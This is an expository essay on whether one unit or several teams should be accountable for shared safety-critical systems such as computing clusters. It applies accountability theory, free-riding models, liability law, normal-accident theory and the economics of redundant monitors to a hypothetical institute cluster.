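# Centralised versus distributed accountability for shared safety-critical infrastructure

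## What does it mean for one unit to be accountable for a shared system?

Shared infrastructure is any system that several teams or organisations depend on and that none of them can fully protect alone. Examples include power grids, emergency-call networks, the computing clusters on which AI companies train their models, and the services that monitor those clusters for trouble. Such a system is safety-critical when its failure can cause serious harm to people or to other organisations. One unit can hold the authority and money to keep the system secure and working, along with the duty to answer for the result, or several teams can divide all three among themselves. Computing managers had debated this choice for nearly twenty years when King (1984), in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, reported that nobody had found an arrangement that suited every organisation.

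People in this debate often misunderstand each other because "accountable" and "centralised" each have several meanings. A hypothetical example helps to separate these meanings. Three research groups at an institute, working on climate, proteins and language, share one computing cluster. A single monitoring service collects logs from every machine and raises an alert when something looks wrong. A single on-call rota assigns an engineer to handle the alerts each week. Late on a Saturday night, the service raises an alert because an intruder is using a login key that a student in the climate group left in a public code repository. The engineer on call belongs to the protein group.

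### Doing, deciding and answering

The engineer is responsible for dealing with the alert, but that does not make her accountable for the break-in. *Accountability and responsibility defined* (McGrath and Whitty, 2018) defines responsibility as the obligation to perform a task satisfactorily, and accountability as the liability to ensure that somebody does so. Project managers make the same distinction in a RACI chart, a grid showing who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed for each task. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* gives the R to the person who does the work and the A to the person who ultimately answers for it. If the institute has a head of computing, she may be accountable for the break-in even if she slept through Saturday night.

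A chart with an A in it does not show to whom the unit is accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is whoever is entitled to an explanation, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though they need not follow every time, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. A web page that lists the cluster's outages therefore provides transparency but not accountability. The same is true of a mailing list on which the three groups tell one another about faults. The head of computing is accountable if the institute's director can call her in, question her, and act on what he hears.

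A third element is decision rights. In *Don't Just Lead, Govern*, Weill (2004) gives a decision right to whoever makes a certain type of decision, and an input right to those who have a say in it beforehand. On Saturday night, the decision is whether to disable the climate group's account, which would kill a simulation that has been running for nine days. If the engineer may do this on her own judgement, she has halt authority, the right to stop a system or activity without first getting the agreement of those who use it. If she must telephone the head of the climate group for a decision, the head has the decision right and she has only an input right, and the intruder may still be in the system while she waits for an answer.

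A sensible organisation gives accountability and decision rights to the same people, but the two work at different times. Bovens describes accountability as retrospective, because people account for what they have already done. Control also includes orders, budgets and rules that direct conduct in advance. Accountability affects future conduct only because people who expect to face questions adjust what they do. This helps if they are able to adjust it. A head of computing who must answer for every break-in, but who cannot refuse a badly configured machine or close an account, can do little to prevent break-ins except warn people. The opposite mismatch is just as awkward, as when the language group has the right to switch off log collection on its machines because it slows their jobs, but never has to answer for what the monitoring service then misses. The Open Group's *Agile Governance*,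 part of a standard from an industry consortium, attributes dysfunctional organisations to this lack of fit between authority, responsibility and accountability.

Suppose the director wants to know on Monday why the intruder had six hours on the cluster. The student leaked the key, the language group had switched off its logs, and the engineer did not know whether she was allowed to act. All of this may be true, but the director still has nobody who can answer for the six hours. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and sets out four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can judge the organisation as a single actor; it can start at the top, letting the person in charge answer first and question her subordinates afterwards; it can hold any member answerable for everything; or it can judge each individual on what they contributed. Making one unit accountable for a shared system usually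 means starting at the top. Bovens thinks judging individuals on their own contribution is morally far more adequate, since the person at the top may have done little wrong. But the forum then has to work out who did what, which is hard for an outsider.

### Four jobs that "centralise" can refer to

The institute's director may conclude that security needs centralising, but "centralising" is also ambiguous. King distinguished three things that people centralise: control (who makes the decisions), location (where the equipment stands) and function (where in the organisation an activity sits). A system can be centralised in location but not in control, or the reverse. For example, three groups can control a cluster in a single basement. For the safety of a shared system, it helps to consider four jobs separately.

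- Setting standards: deciding, for example, that every login needs a second factor and that every machine keeps its logs for ninety days.
- Operating the system: installing updates, opening accounts, replacing disks.
- Checking it: finding out whether the machines really do keep their logs for ninety days.
- Responding to incidents: taking the alert, containing the intruder, restoring service.

The institute can assign each of these four tasks to the centre or to the groups, independently of the others. It might issue one rulebook and leave each group to update its own machines. Or one team might run all the machines while each group writes the rules for its share, much as a hosting company runs servers to its customers' specifications. One auditor can check machines that the three groups run themselves, and each group can send somebody to test the machines that hold its data even if a central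 team runs them. A single on-call rota can cover incidents on machines that three different teams look after by day, or each group can deal with its own break-ins on a cluster that one team runs.

King's argument suggests that the four jobs, though separable on paper, become harder to keep separate after a few years of disputes. He wrote that an organisation can in theory combine any degree of centralised control with any degree of centralised location and function, but he thought only some combinations last in practice. In his view, facilities cannot be more centralised than control over them, nor functions more centralised than facilities. He argued that people cannot share control equally, because as soon as one side loses a dispute, the other side evidently has control of that issue. He was reasoning from the experience of data-processing departments and had no measurements of failed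 combinations, and his three dimensions do not match the four jobs neatly. Still, his argument applies to at least one case. If a central team runs the machines to three rulebooks, then sooner or later the climate group's rules will require an open network port that the protein group's rules forbid, and the team will choose between them. From then on the team sets the standard, regardless of the rulebooks, because it has the machines.

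### Four arrangements and how to tell them apart

Most real arrangements resemble one of four types, which differ in how much they concentrate.

Under a single owner, one central unit holds authority over a shared system on behalf of all its users. It sets the standards, runs the machines, responds to incidents and pays for all of it. The three groups are its customers. They may sit on a board, but only to advise.

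In a federated arrangement, the central unit sets and enforces standards, while local teams run their own parts of the system and are accountable for them. The climate group buys and maintains its own machines, and the centre can disconnect them from the network if they fall below the standard. Weill uses "federal" for a different model, in which the centre and the business units make a decision jointly. He thought this was probably the hardest of his models to use, because leaders of the whole enterprise and leaders of its units want different things.

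A coordinator may circulate warnings, draw up the rota and even run the monitoring service, but it has no power to compel other groups, so it cannot make the language group switch its logs back on. *Modes of Network Governance*, by Provan and Kenis, describes such coordinators among legally separate organisations that pursue a common goal. In some networks, the members or an outside authority set up an administrative organisation solely to govern the network, and in a small network it may consist of one person. In others, one member takes the lead, often because it is the largest or controls the funds. Neither arrangement gives the coordinator hierarchical authority, and members follow the rules voluntarily.

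Peers bound only by contract have no centre. Each group owns a third of the cluster, and an agreement sets out what each owes the others. The closest arrangement in Provan and Kenis is shared governance, in which the members make all decisions together. They expected this to work when trust is widespread across the network, members agree on its goals, and there are fewer than about six to eight members. They drew these propositions from earlier research and did not test them. Three research groups on the same corridor would easily meet these conditions. Separate companies face further difficulties, including rivalry and liability.

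Asking who can stop the system, who pays for its protection, and who answers when it fails is a better guide to which arrangement an organisation has than names are. The answers for the cluster follow.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the cluster? | Who pays for its protection? | Who answers when it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single owner | The central unit | The central unit, from its own budget | The head of the central unit |
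| Federated | The central unit, where a group breaches the standards; each group, for its own machines | The central unit for standards and enforcement; each group for its own machines | Each group for its own machines; the central unit for the standards and their enforcement |
| Coordinator | Each group, for its own machines; the coordinator can only ask | The groups, which also fund the coordinator | Each group for its own part; nobody for the whole |
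| Peers under contract | Each group, for its own machines, and otherwise only as the contract allows | Each group, up to what it has promised | Each group to the others, for breach of contract |

The question about stopping distinguishes a federated arrangement from a coordinator, though the two can look identical on an organisation chart. The difference can be small. In King's sketch of an intermediate arrangement, a central group issues guidelines for the departments, then either enforces them itself or suggests to higher management when to do so. If a security office can only recommend disconnection, and the director never agrees to it, the office is a coordinator whatever its title. The question about money matters because a unit with the right to set standards also needs staff to enforce them, and because dividing the bill invites free riding, where units spend too little on protection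 because others bear part of the loss or do part of the work. The question about answering depends on Bovens's forum, which requires a named person, somebody entitled to question that person, and something that could happen as a result.

The test has to look past the founding documents. Kommunedata, a national computing service that Denmark's local governments set up together, was on paper a federation of independent users, but King argued that the federation had in effect put the facility's managers in charge. A board of members could give some direction and dismiss the director, but it could not practically run the service from above. He added that in most such consortia, some members soon want to leave and build their own service. Whether members have kept control depends on whether they can leave. By that reasoning, the three research groups could sign a contract as equals, move all their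 data to one machine room, and find five years later that their shared system had a single owner.

### Why practitioners answer "both"

For *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked twelve experts whether they agreed that companies should manage responsible AI (the rules and reviews that keep their use of AI ethical and safe) in one specific function rather than across many. Half agreed or strongly agreed, but in their written comments eleven of the twelve wanted management to be both centralised and decentralised.

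The comments explain the oddity. David Hardoon, who runs a data company in the Philippines, strongly agreed with the statement but said that putting the rules into practice must be decentralised. Paula Goldman of Salesforce neither agreed nor disagreed; she said that different functions need to handle different areas and that an oversight function above them is critical. The two would organise the work in nearly the same way, but they rated the statement differently because it does not distinguish setting the rules from carrying them out. Some of the disagreement was real. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed because a uniform circuit of control suits complex projects badly. The answers of twelve invited experts cannot settle which arrangement is better, but they do suggest that the statement combined things the experts wanted to keep separate.

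A second reason for answering "both" is that people may count being consulted as sharing the decision. In the 2002 survey of 256 enterprises that Weill reports, more than 80 per cent gave the centre and the business units joint input rights on decisions about the role of computing in the business, applications and investment. Far fewer shared the right to decide. A manager whom the centre regularly consults and the executive who overrules him can both honestly describe the decision as joint.

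Responsibility for responding to incidents can also overlap. In the *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* (2026), by Deloitte and the association of state chief information officers (NASCIO), the security chiefs of the fifty US states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands described how their governments respond to a cyber incident. Seventy-six per cent said they use a response team, 71 per cent a central security group, and 33 per cent individual agencies. The shares total more than 100 per cent because many states use more than one of these. The figures don't show who gives the orders when the response team and the agency disagree.

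Two surveys show that companies centralise some tasks and not others, a difference that one label for the whole company would hide. McKinsey's *The state of AI*, a July 2024 survey of 1,491 people, covered how companies organise different parts of their work with AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that 57 per cent had fully centralised risk and compliance, and only 13 per cent had fully distributed it. For technical staff, the centralised share was 29 per cent, and about half used a mixture. Weill had found similar variation two decades earlier. IT executives alone decided on the overall technical architecture in 73 per cent of enterprises and on shared infrastructure in 59 per cent, while no single pattern accounted for more than 30 per cent of decisions about which applications the business needed. Nearly all his respondents were chief information officers, who may well have overestimated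 their own control, and neither survey measured whether the centralised firms were any safer.

MIT Sloan Management Review advised having a central team but spelling out its decision rights, since otherwise the team would have responsibility without authority. Defining those rights requires narrower questions than the one the panel received. If the institute's director asks whether to centralise or distribute the cluster's security, he can expect everyone to answer "both", but they will have to answer yes or no if he asks whether the on-call engineer may cut off the climate group at two in the morning without telephoning its head.

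## Why are shared systems under-protected when responsibility is divided?

The language group switched off its logs because logging slowed its jobs. It got all the benefit of the faster jobs but bore perhaps a third of the harm when an intruder spent six hours on the cluster. This can happen without recklessness, because any team that weighs the burden of protection against only its own losses ignores the other teams' losses and so does too little to protect the system. The theoretical case for one accountable unit starts from this problem, since a unit that answers for the whole system has to count everybody's losses.

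### How separate efforts combine

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which builds on a 1983 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, gives the most exact version of the argument. It treats reliability as a public good, which benefits every user, including those who did nothing to provide it. Two organisations choose effort levels x1 and x2. A rule F turns the two efforts into one level of protection, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. Organisation i gains a value vi if the system works and pays ci for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is P(F)·vi − ci·xi. More protection always raises the probability that the system works, but each further unit raises it by less than the one before.

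The outcome depends heavily on F, the way individual efforts combine. Varian illustrates three possibilities with a city under attack. If the strength of the wall depends on all the builders' work, F is the sum of their efforts. If the attackers climb over at the lowest point, F is the smallest effort, or the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, F is the largest effort, or the best shot. A computing cluster can contain all three. An intruder needs only one leaked key, every hour anyone spends hunting for bugs adds to the total, and one good backup is enough even if two others are corrupt.

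| How efforts combine | Formula for F | Who does the work under self-interest | Who does it in the joint interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x1 + x2 | Only the organisation with the highest value relative to its cost | Only the organisation with the lowest cost |
| Weakest link | min(x1, x2) | Everyone, at the level that suits the organisation with the lowest value relative to its cost | Everyone equally, usually at a higher level |
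| Best shot | max(x1, x2) | As for total effort | As for total effort |

When protection depends on the organisations' total effort, each is willing to pay for more only until the next unit would cost it more than that unit is worth to it. The organisation that gets the most value for its money is willing to provide the most, and once it has done so, the others have no reason to add any, so they free ride. The resulting level of protection is too low, because the organisation doing the work ignores what the system is worth to the others. It may also be the wrong organisation to do the work, since the one that values the system most cannot always protect it most cheaply.

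In a weakest-link system nobody can free ride in this way, because an organisation that does nothing leaves the whole system unprotected, itself included. But nobody gains by doing more than the least willing participant, so that participant sets the level of protection for all. The organisations could also settle at any lower level, each waiting for the others to do more. Varian treats the highest of these levels as the likely outcome, since everyone prefers it.

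### A university and a hospital share a network

Suppose a university and a hospital share a network, and a year without a serious failure is worth 10 to each. Let the chance of such a year be P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where x is effort. The chance is zero with no effort and approaches certainty as effort grows, rising at a rate of e^(−x).

In the first case, total effort, each unit of effort costs either organisation 1. An organisation that counts only its own benefit stops adding effort when 10·e^(−x) = 1. Total effort is then ln 10, or about 2.30, and the chance of a good year is 0.90. If the organisations counted the benefit to both, they would stop when 20·e^(−x) = 1, at ln 20, or about 3.00, and the chance would be 0.95. Self-interest therefore leaves the chance of failure at 0.10, twice the level that would be best for the two organisations together.

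Because the university and the hospital are identical in this example, the model determines their total effort but not how they divide it. If the university pays for everything, it nets 9 − 2.30 = 6.70 while the hospital nets 9. Each would therefore prefer to commit first to spending nothing on security, leaving the other to pay. Varian found that letting organisations commit in turn never improves reliability in the total-effort case. It may reduce reliability when the organisation with the higher value relative to its cost goes first and leaves the work to the other. He advises making the organisation with the lower value relative to its cost go first.

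Now suppose that the network is a weakest-link system, and that each unit of protection costs the university 1 but costs the hospital 5, because the hospital's scanners run on old software that only the manufacturer can update. The university would be willing to make an effort of ln 10, but the hospital stops at ln 2, about 0.69, where 10·e^(−x) = 5. The university has no reason to go further than the hospital, so the chance of a good year is 0.50. At the joint optimum, the combined marginal value equals the combined marginal cost, 20·e^(−x) = 6. Each then makes an effort of ln(20/6), about 1.20, and the chance rises to 0.70.

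| | Self-interest | Joint optimum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort by each | 0.69 | 1.20 | +0.51 |
| Chance of a good year | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Net benefit to the university | 4.31 | 5.80 | +1.49 |
| Net benefit to the hospital | 1.53 | 0.98 | −0.55 |
| Net benefit to both | 5.84 | 6.78 | +0.94 |

The university would gain 1.49 from the move and the hospital would lose 0.55, for a combined gain of 0.94. Because the hospital would lose, the move will not happen unless someone pays the hospital or the two pool their money and spend it regardless of which of them it protects.

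To raise the hospital's effort, the university has to tie its payment to that effort. With a lump sum, the hospital's best choice would still be 0.69, and it could spend the money on nurses. If the university instead paid 2 of the 5 that each unit beyond 0.69 costs, the hospital would choose exactly 1.20, and each would be about 0.47 better off.

Authority alone is a poor substitute for being able to fund the work. A central unit that could disconnect the hospital might order it to reach 1.20, and the hospital might obey, since a net benefit of 0.98 is better than having no network. But the order would leave the hospital worse off, giving it good reason to appeal, ask for another year, and do whatever would pass for 1.20 on the day of the inspection. A central unit that can pay for the scanner updates avoids much of this trouble.

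Pooling may also change what attackers do. In another model by Varian, the attacker also pays for effort, and the chance of failure depends on the difference between the attacker's effort and the defender's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to value, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter an attack. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to spend all it can. The university alone has a ratio of 1 to 10, or 0.10, so it would have to spend all it could against an attacker with a ratio of 0.07. A unit that defended the network at the same cost, but counted its value to both organisations, would have a ratio of 0.05, and the same attacker would give up.

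### When the gap is small

In a weakest-link system, the argument for a central unit is weaker when the participants are alike. Varian shows that if all members have the same values and costs, self-interest leads to the joint optimum, however many members there are. If the hospital's costs were the same as the university's, each would choose ln 10 on its own and a central unit could add nothing. Similarity does not help in a total-effort system. Ten organisations like the university would still reach only 0.90 between them, because none would add effort beyond that point, while the joint optimum would rise to 0.99.

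Adding members of differing ability tends to help a system that depends on total effort, because a newcomer may be unusually good at the work, and to harm one that depends on its weakest link, because a newcomer may be unusually bad at it. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* treats incentives as becoming as important as technical design in making systems dependable. It concludes that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers, because one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, whereas testing may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. For a shared cluster, the same reasoning suggests setting strict criteria for who may hold a key but letting many people report faults.

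People may also free ride less than all this implies. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, observed that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts, and suggested that one reason is that contributions do not always simply add up. In their experiments, players moved in turn under each of the three rules. As the theory predicted, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, and the results supported this ranking strongly. Real organisations make decisions through budget committees, unlike players in a game, so the experiments are little guide to how much free riding differs between the rules in practice. They suggest that anybody who wants to centralise a shared system should first work out which rule it follows.

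### When nobody can see who did too little

The university's offer to pay for extra effort works only if it can see the effort. Often it can't. A cluster that goes a year without a break-in may have had three careful groups, or two careful groups and some luck. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams in this position, where everyone can observe the joint result but not what each member contributed. (Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when somebody else bears part of the cost.)

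He proved that if the members divide the whole joint result among themselves, no way of dividing it gives all of them a reason to make the efficient effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, works through the proof, and the three research groups can illustrate it. At the efficient level, the last pound's worth of effort by any group adds one pound to the joint result. A group that withholds that effort saves a pound, so it will slack unless it loses at least a pound as a result. Since nobody knows which group slacked, each of the three would have to lose a pound. But the joint result has fallen by only one pound, so if the groups always share out exactly what there is, their losses can total only one pound. If they share equally, the slacker saves a pound and loses about 33 pence.

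A team can avoid this problem by not dividing the whole joint result among its members. In a scheme that Border describes, each member receives a fixed bonus that more than compensates for its effort if the joint result reaches the efficient level, and all receive nothing if it falls short. Any member that slacks would lose its whole bonus, so none does. The bonuses add up to less than the result, and somebody outside the team keeps the remainder. Holmstrom assigns this role to a principal, a person above the team who administers the rewards, and argues that this gives firms which partly separate ownership from labour an advantage over partnerships. The institute's director could apply the scheme by promising every group new machines only if a year passes without a break-in. Three groups bound only by a contract would need to find an outsider to hold the money.

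This supports a centre that controls rewards but does not necessarily run the machines, so a federated arrangement would satisfy it as well as a single owner would. However, the proof concerns results that depend only on effort, whereas a clever intruder may defeat three diligent groups, who would then all lose their machines. The outsider also does best when the team only just misses the target, because he then keeps nearly the full result and pays no bonuses. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016) cites later work showing that teams can often get close to efficient effort without an outsider, if they accept small departures from it that make a cheat easier to identify. Good logs would also help the groups see what each of them did, which would reduce their need for somebody to punish them all.

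A related model by Holmström and Paul Milgrom bears on whether protection should be a part-time duty. When a worker has two tasks and only one is easy to measure, rewarding that one draws effort away from the other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentions a field experiment in Chinese factories in which a bonus for each item produced raised output but lowered quality. A research group is in much the same position, since its director can count papers but not prevented break-ins. Giving protection to people who have no papers to write removes that temptation, but other rewards can create a similar one. A security unit whose bonus depends on the hours the cluster is running, for example, will be reluctant to take it down for repairs.

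### When everyone had a hand in it

A team may know exactly who did what and still find nobody to hold to account. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) described this problem of many hands in government before Bovens took it up.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines an excuse that is common when responsibility is divided, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In a large organisation this is often true, because people are replaceable. Thompson rejects the excuse because if one official may use it, every official may, and then nobody is responsible. He instead counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had no other action been sufficient to produce it. He thinks investigators could identify individual faults much more often than they do, but accepts that the faults they find may add up to much less than the harm.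 When a student leaks a key and an engineer hesitates, for example, neither has done anything to deserve the blame for nine days of lost work and a stolen data set.

He proposes making named people responsible in advance for how the organisation divides its duties. They would watch for structural defects and either correct them or recommend corrections. If they fail, everyone knows whom to question, even when many people contributed to the eventual disaster. This matters for prevention as well as fairness, because penalties work poorly on people who could not reasonably have thought the outcome was theirs to prevent.

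Thompson applies this to the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, when an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, killing eleven workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Several American agencies oversaw offshore drilling, but none had overall authority. Thompson thinks this probably contributed to the disaster. But the case does not isolate the effect of divided oversight, because the main regulator was also responsible for promoting drilling and its senior officials had overly close ties to the industry. A single agency with sole authority and the same conflict of interest might have done no better.

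Adding one more person to blame does not bring anyone closer to the joint optimum. Thompson's other example, which is more like the hospital's, illustrates this. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 proposed a single director who would answer for coordinating American intelligence. The government created the post, but by Thompson's account the director never received the budgetary and personnel authority to do the job.

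Thompson does not recommend putting everything under one head. In 1980 he rejected both hierarchical and collective responsibility and, like Bovens, preferred to judge individuals by what they caused and what they could have done differently. His later proposals for offshore drilling would split conflicting tasks between agencies and add a citizens' council to give the government a different view from that of officials and oil executives. He admits the irony of adding hands to solve a problem of many hands, but the new ones would have precisely defined duties. His argument supports giving each job a clear owner, especially the job of dividing up the others, but it does not support having one unit set the rules, run the machines and assess its own performance.

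### Could damages or a bargain do the same job?

Shared systems are under-protected because organisations ignore one another's losses. A central unit is one way to make them take those losses into account, and charging them for the losses is another. The *Economics and Security Resource Page* recounts Varian's example of cash-machine fraud, in which banks suffered less fraud in countries where customers had strong rights, because the banks could not dismiss complaints and so took more care. These countries may differ in other ways, but the example illustrates how moving a loss to the party able to prevent it could improve protection without changing who runs the system.

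When reliability depends on total effort, Varian would fine the organisation that can prevent failure at the lowest cost, and set the fine equal to the others' losses. If the university must pay 10 whenever the network fails, on top of the 10 it loses itself, it will choose an effort of ln 20. Strict liability, under which the university pays the 10 to the hospital as compensation whether or not it was careless, gives it the same incentive. The hospital then makes no effort, but in the total-effort case one organisation should make none anyway.

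Full compensation fails in a weakest-link system because a hospital that will receive 10 whether or not the network works has no reason to spend anything on it, and if the hospital makes no effort, the network has no protection. Varian shows that a negligence rule can solve this problem. A court sets a standard of due care, and an organisation pays for the other's losses only if it fell below the standard. If the standard is 1.20 for the university and the hospital, and the university meets it, the hospital nets 0.98 by meeting it too. If the hospital stops just short, it faces a 30 per cent chance of owing 10, an expected bill of 3, and nets about −2.02. The hospital will therefore meet the standard, and the network will reach 0.70 without a central unit or a common budget, although the hospital still bears the 0.55.

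Liability is a serious alternative to a central unit, provided that the courts work as the model requires. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that decide between suing people after an accident and regulating them beforehand: how much the authority and the parties each know about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer. A central unit that sets standards is roughly equivalent to the regulator. The second and third factors count against relying on liability for shared systems. A small participant can let in an intruder who does more damage than its whole budget could cover, and it may be hard to prove afterwards whose machine let the intruder in. Groups inside one institute do not normally sue one another at all, though a director could charge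 the damage to their budgets.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that either liability or regulation can work better, because regulators lack knowledge of the risk, while the threat of a lawsuit loses force when people might not have to pay. He finds that using both is generally best. In a shared network, a central body would then set minimum standards, and members would still pay for the harm they cause.

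The university and the hospital could also agree on a payment. Any amount between 0.55 and 1.49 would leave both better off, provided that the university can check what it is buying. Two organisations may well manage to agree, but twenty would find it harder. If nineteen of them stand to gain from the hospital's new software, each would prefer the other eighteen to pay for it, so they may free ride on the payment too. This gives some theoretical support to Provan and Kenis's expectation that joint governance by members suits small networks.

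A due-care standard and a central unit share a weakness, because both require somebody to know that the right level of effort is 1.20. A judge or a head of security would need to know what the network is worth to each organisation and what protection costs them, and the hospital is the best source on its own costs. If the hospital persuades the standard-setter that a unit of protection costs it 8 instead of 5, the standard falls to about 0.80. The hospital then nets 1.51 instead of 0.98, and the chance of a good year drops from 0.70 to 0.55.

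## What can go wrong when authority is concentrated?

If the hospital overstates its costs and nobody at the centre can tell, the centre will set the wrong standard. Defenders of distributed accountability think that central units often lack such knowledge, and that this gap does the most harm when something is already going wrong. They also see a benefit in having more than one team do the job, since the second may catch what the first missed.

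### Systems that need central and local control at once

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain why small faults sometimes bring down plants that are full of safeguards. He classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily understand, and linear when people can trace a fault from cause to effect. Coupling is tight when processes run fast and in a fixed order with little slack, so that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. If a lecturer is sick, another can fill in, and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that such a system would eventually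 have a serious accident however hard its staff tried to prevent one.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of the reactor core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, he attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of them separately, but together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what the others were missing.

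Perrow concluded from this that systems which are both tightly coupled and complex face a dilemma. Tight coupling requires central decisions, because events move quickly and only people at the top can see the state of the whole, but complexity requires local decisions, because only the operators close to a fault can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. On the institute's cluster, somebody needs the power to stop every machine at once if an intruder is moving between them. But the strange traffic on Saturday night may just be the language group's new data loader, which only that group would recognise. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a system to be centralised and decentralised at the same time. Most of the risky systems he studied were too centralised, which he attributed to the preferences of designers and managers, although he accepted that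 immediate central responses had advantages. He saw no clear solution except expensive redesign. Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, proposed splitting such systems into units joined by monitored links, even though this would make them less efficient.

High reliability theorists, a rival school, are more hopeful that an organisation can manage both. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists conditions for safety that include leaders who put safety first, several independent channels for making decisions, and authority for the people closest to a problem to respond quickly. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against accidents and near misses in America's nuclear defence system, and Perrow reports that Sagan found high reliability theory wanting.

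However, the dilemma may not apply very often. Perrow did not count the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez disasters as accidents of this kind, because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. He considered such preventable accidents far more common. A central unit with enough money and authority might well prevent many of them, so his theory is a stronger argument against making every decision at the centre than against holding one unit accountable for the result.

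### The case for overlap

Martin Landau, a political scientist, began his 1969 defence of duplication in government by describing a flight on an airliner with a faulty rudder. The pilot landed safely because he could compensate with other features of the aircraft, which Landau called "a very redundant system". Landau thought that reformers of public administration, who tended to see two agencies with overlapping duties as a waste of money, might be removing the duplication that kept a service going when one part of it failed.

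Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces the engineering theory of redundancy to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. In 1956 von Neumann proposed giving the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them produced. The combination could be more reliable than any single machine in it. By the same reasoning, a director who merges two monitoring teams to save money may lose the only people who would have noticed the first team's mistakes. But a second team that sees an intruder and has no authority to act is less useful than a pilot's second set of controls, which he can use without asking anyone.

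The political economist Elinor Ostrom instead made a case for several overlapping centres of authority, an arrangement she called polycentric. *Beyond Markets and States*, her Nobel Prize lecture (Ostrom, 2009), described ways of managing shared resources that fit neither "the market" nor "the state". The idea grew out of work on metropolitan government, and Ostrom also studied a large group of private and public water producers in California. In laboratory experiments, anonymous people who could not communicate took too much from a common resource, much as the theory of free riding predicts. When they were allowed to talk, they took less and earned more between them, although game theory predicted that talk would make no difference. She added that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world challenged the presumption that governments always organise and protect such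 resources better than their users do.

That conclusion is modest, since it allows that the government may sometimes do better. It is also based on resources that people can watch. A farmer who takes too much water leaves a neighbour's field dry, whereas a group that has switched off its logs may do no visible harm until somebody breaks in. Ostrom's evidence is therefore more useful for deciding who should write the cluster's rules than for deciding who should be able to cut off an account at two in the morning. The three groups know what their work requires, and they may follow rules better if they have discussed them.

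### What is a second monitor worth?

Suppose the climate group and the protein group each run a service that monitors the whole cluster. Each service misses 10 per cent of dangerous events, and the on-call engineer acts on an alert from either. If each service's misses are independent of the other's, 1 per cent of dangerous events (0.1 × 0.1) go undetected by both.

In practice the two services will share something, such as the feed that delivers the logs. If each service misses 10 per cent of events, and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of events for that reason. Each also misses about 9 per cent for its own reasons, and these misses coincide in 0.09², or 0.81 per cent, of events. Together, the services miss about 1.8 per cent of events, more than half of them because of the shared cause.

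| Share of each monitor's misses with a common cause | Two monitors both miss | Three monitors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| A quarter | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10.0% | 10.0% |

One central monitor is better than the two groups' monitors together if it misses fewer than 1.8 per cent of events. That is less than a fifth of the rate at which either group's monitor misses them alone. A pooled budget and full-time staff may make this possible, but it would be difficult. If half the misses have a common cause, the central monitor only needs to miss fewer than 5.3 per cent of events. A third monitor would then add almost nothing, and the institute would do better to spend the money on a second log feed.

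All this depends on the engineer being able to act on one alert. If the climate and protein groups must agree before anyone stops a machine, it keeps running whenever either monitor misses an event. This happens in about 18 per cent of events, nearly twice the rate for one monitor alone. But an engineer who can act on either alert must also respond to both services' false alarms, and after several nights of these may respond more slowly to the next alert.

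### How safeguards fail together

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra safeguards can increase the danger they are meant to reduce. Experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, and Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might make the sites less secure. These reasons also apply to monitors.

The first is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. Downer collects examples from aviation and spaceflight. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash, which nobody had considered as a possible cause. On its first flight in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket had two identical guidance computers, and both shut down because of a number too large for them to handle. On a Lockheed L-1011, several engines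 failed because the same maintenance staff had checked all three and left the same seals off each. In each case, multiplying the separate chances of failure of the engines or computers would have made the craft look safe.

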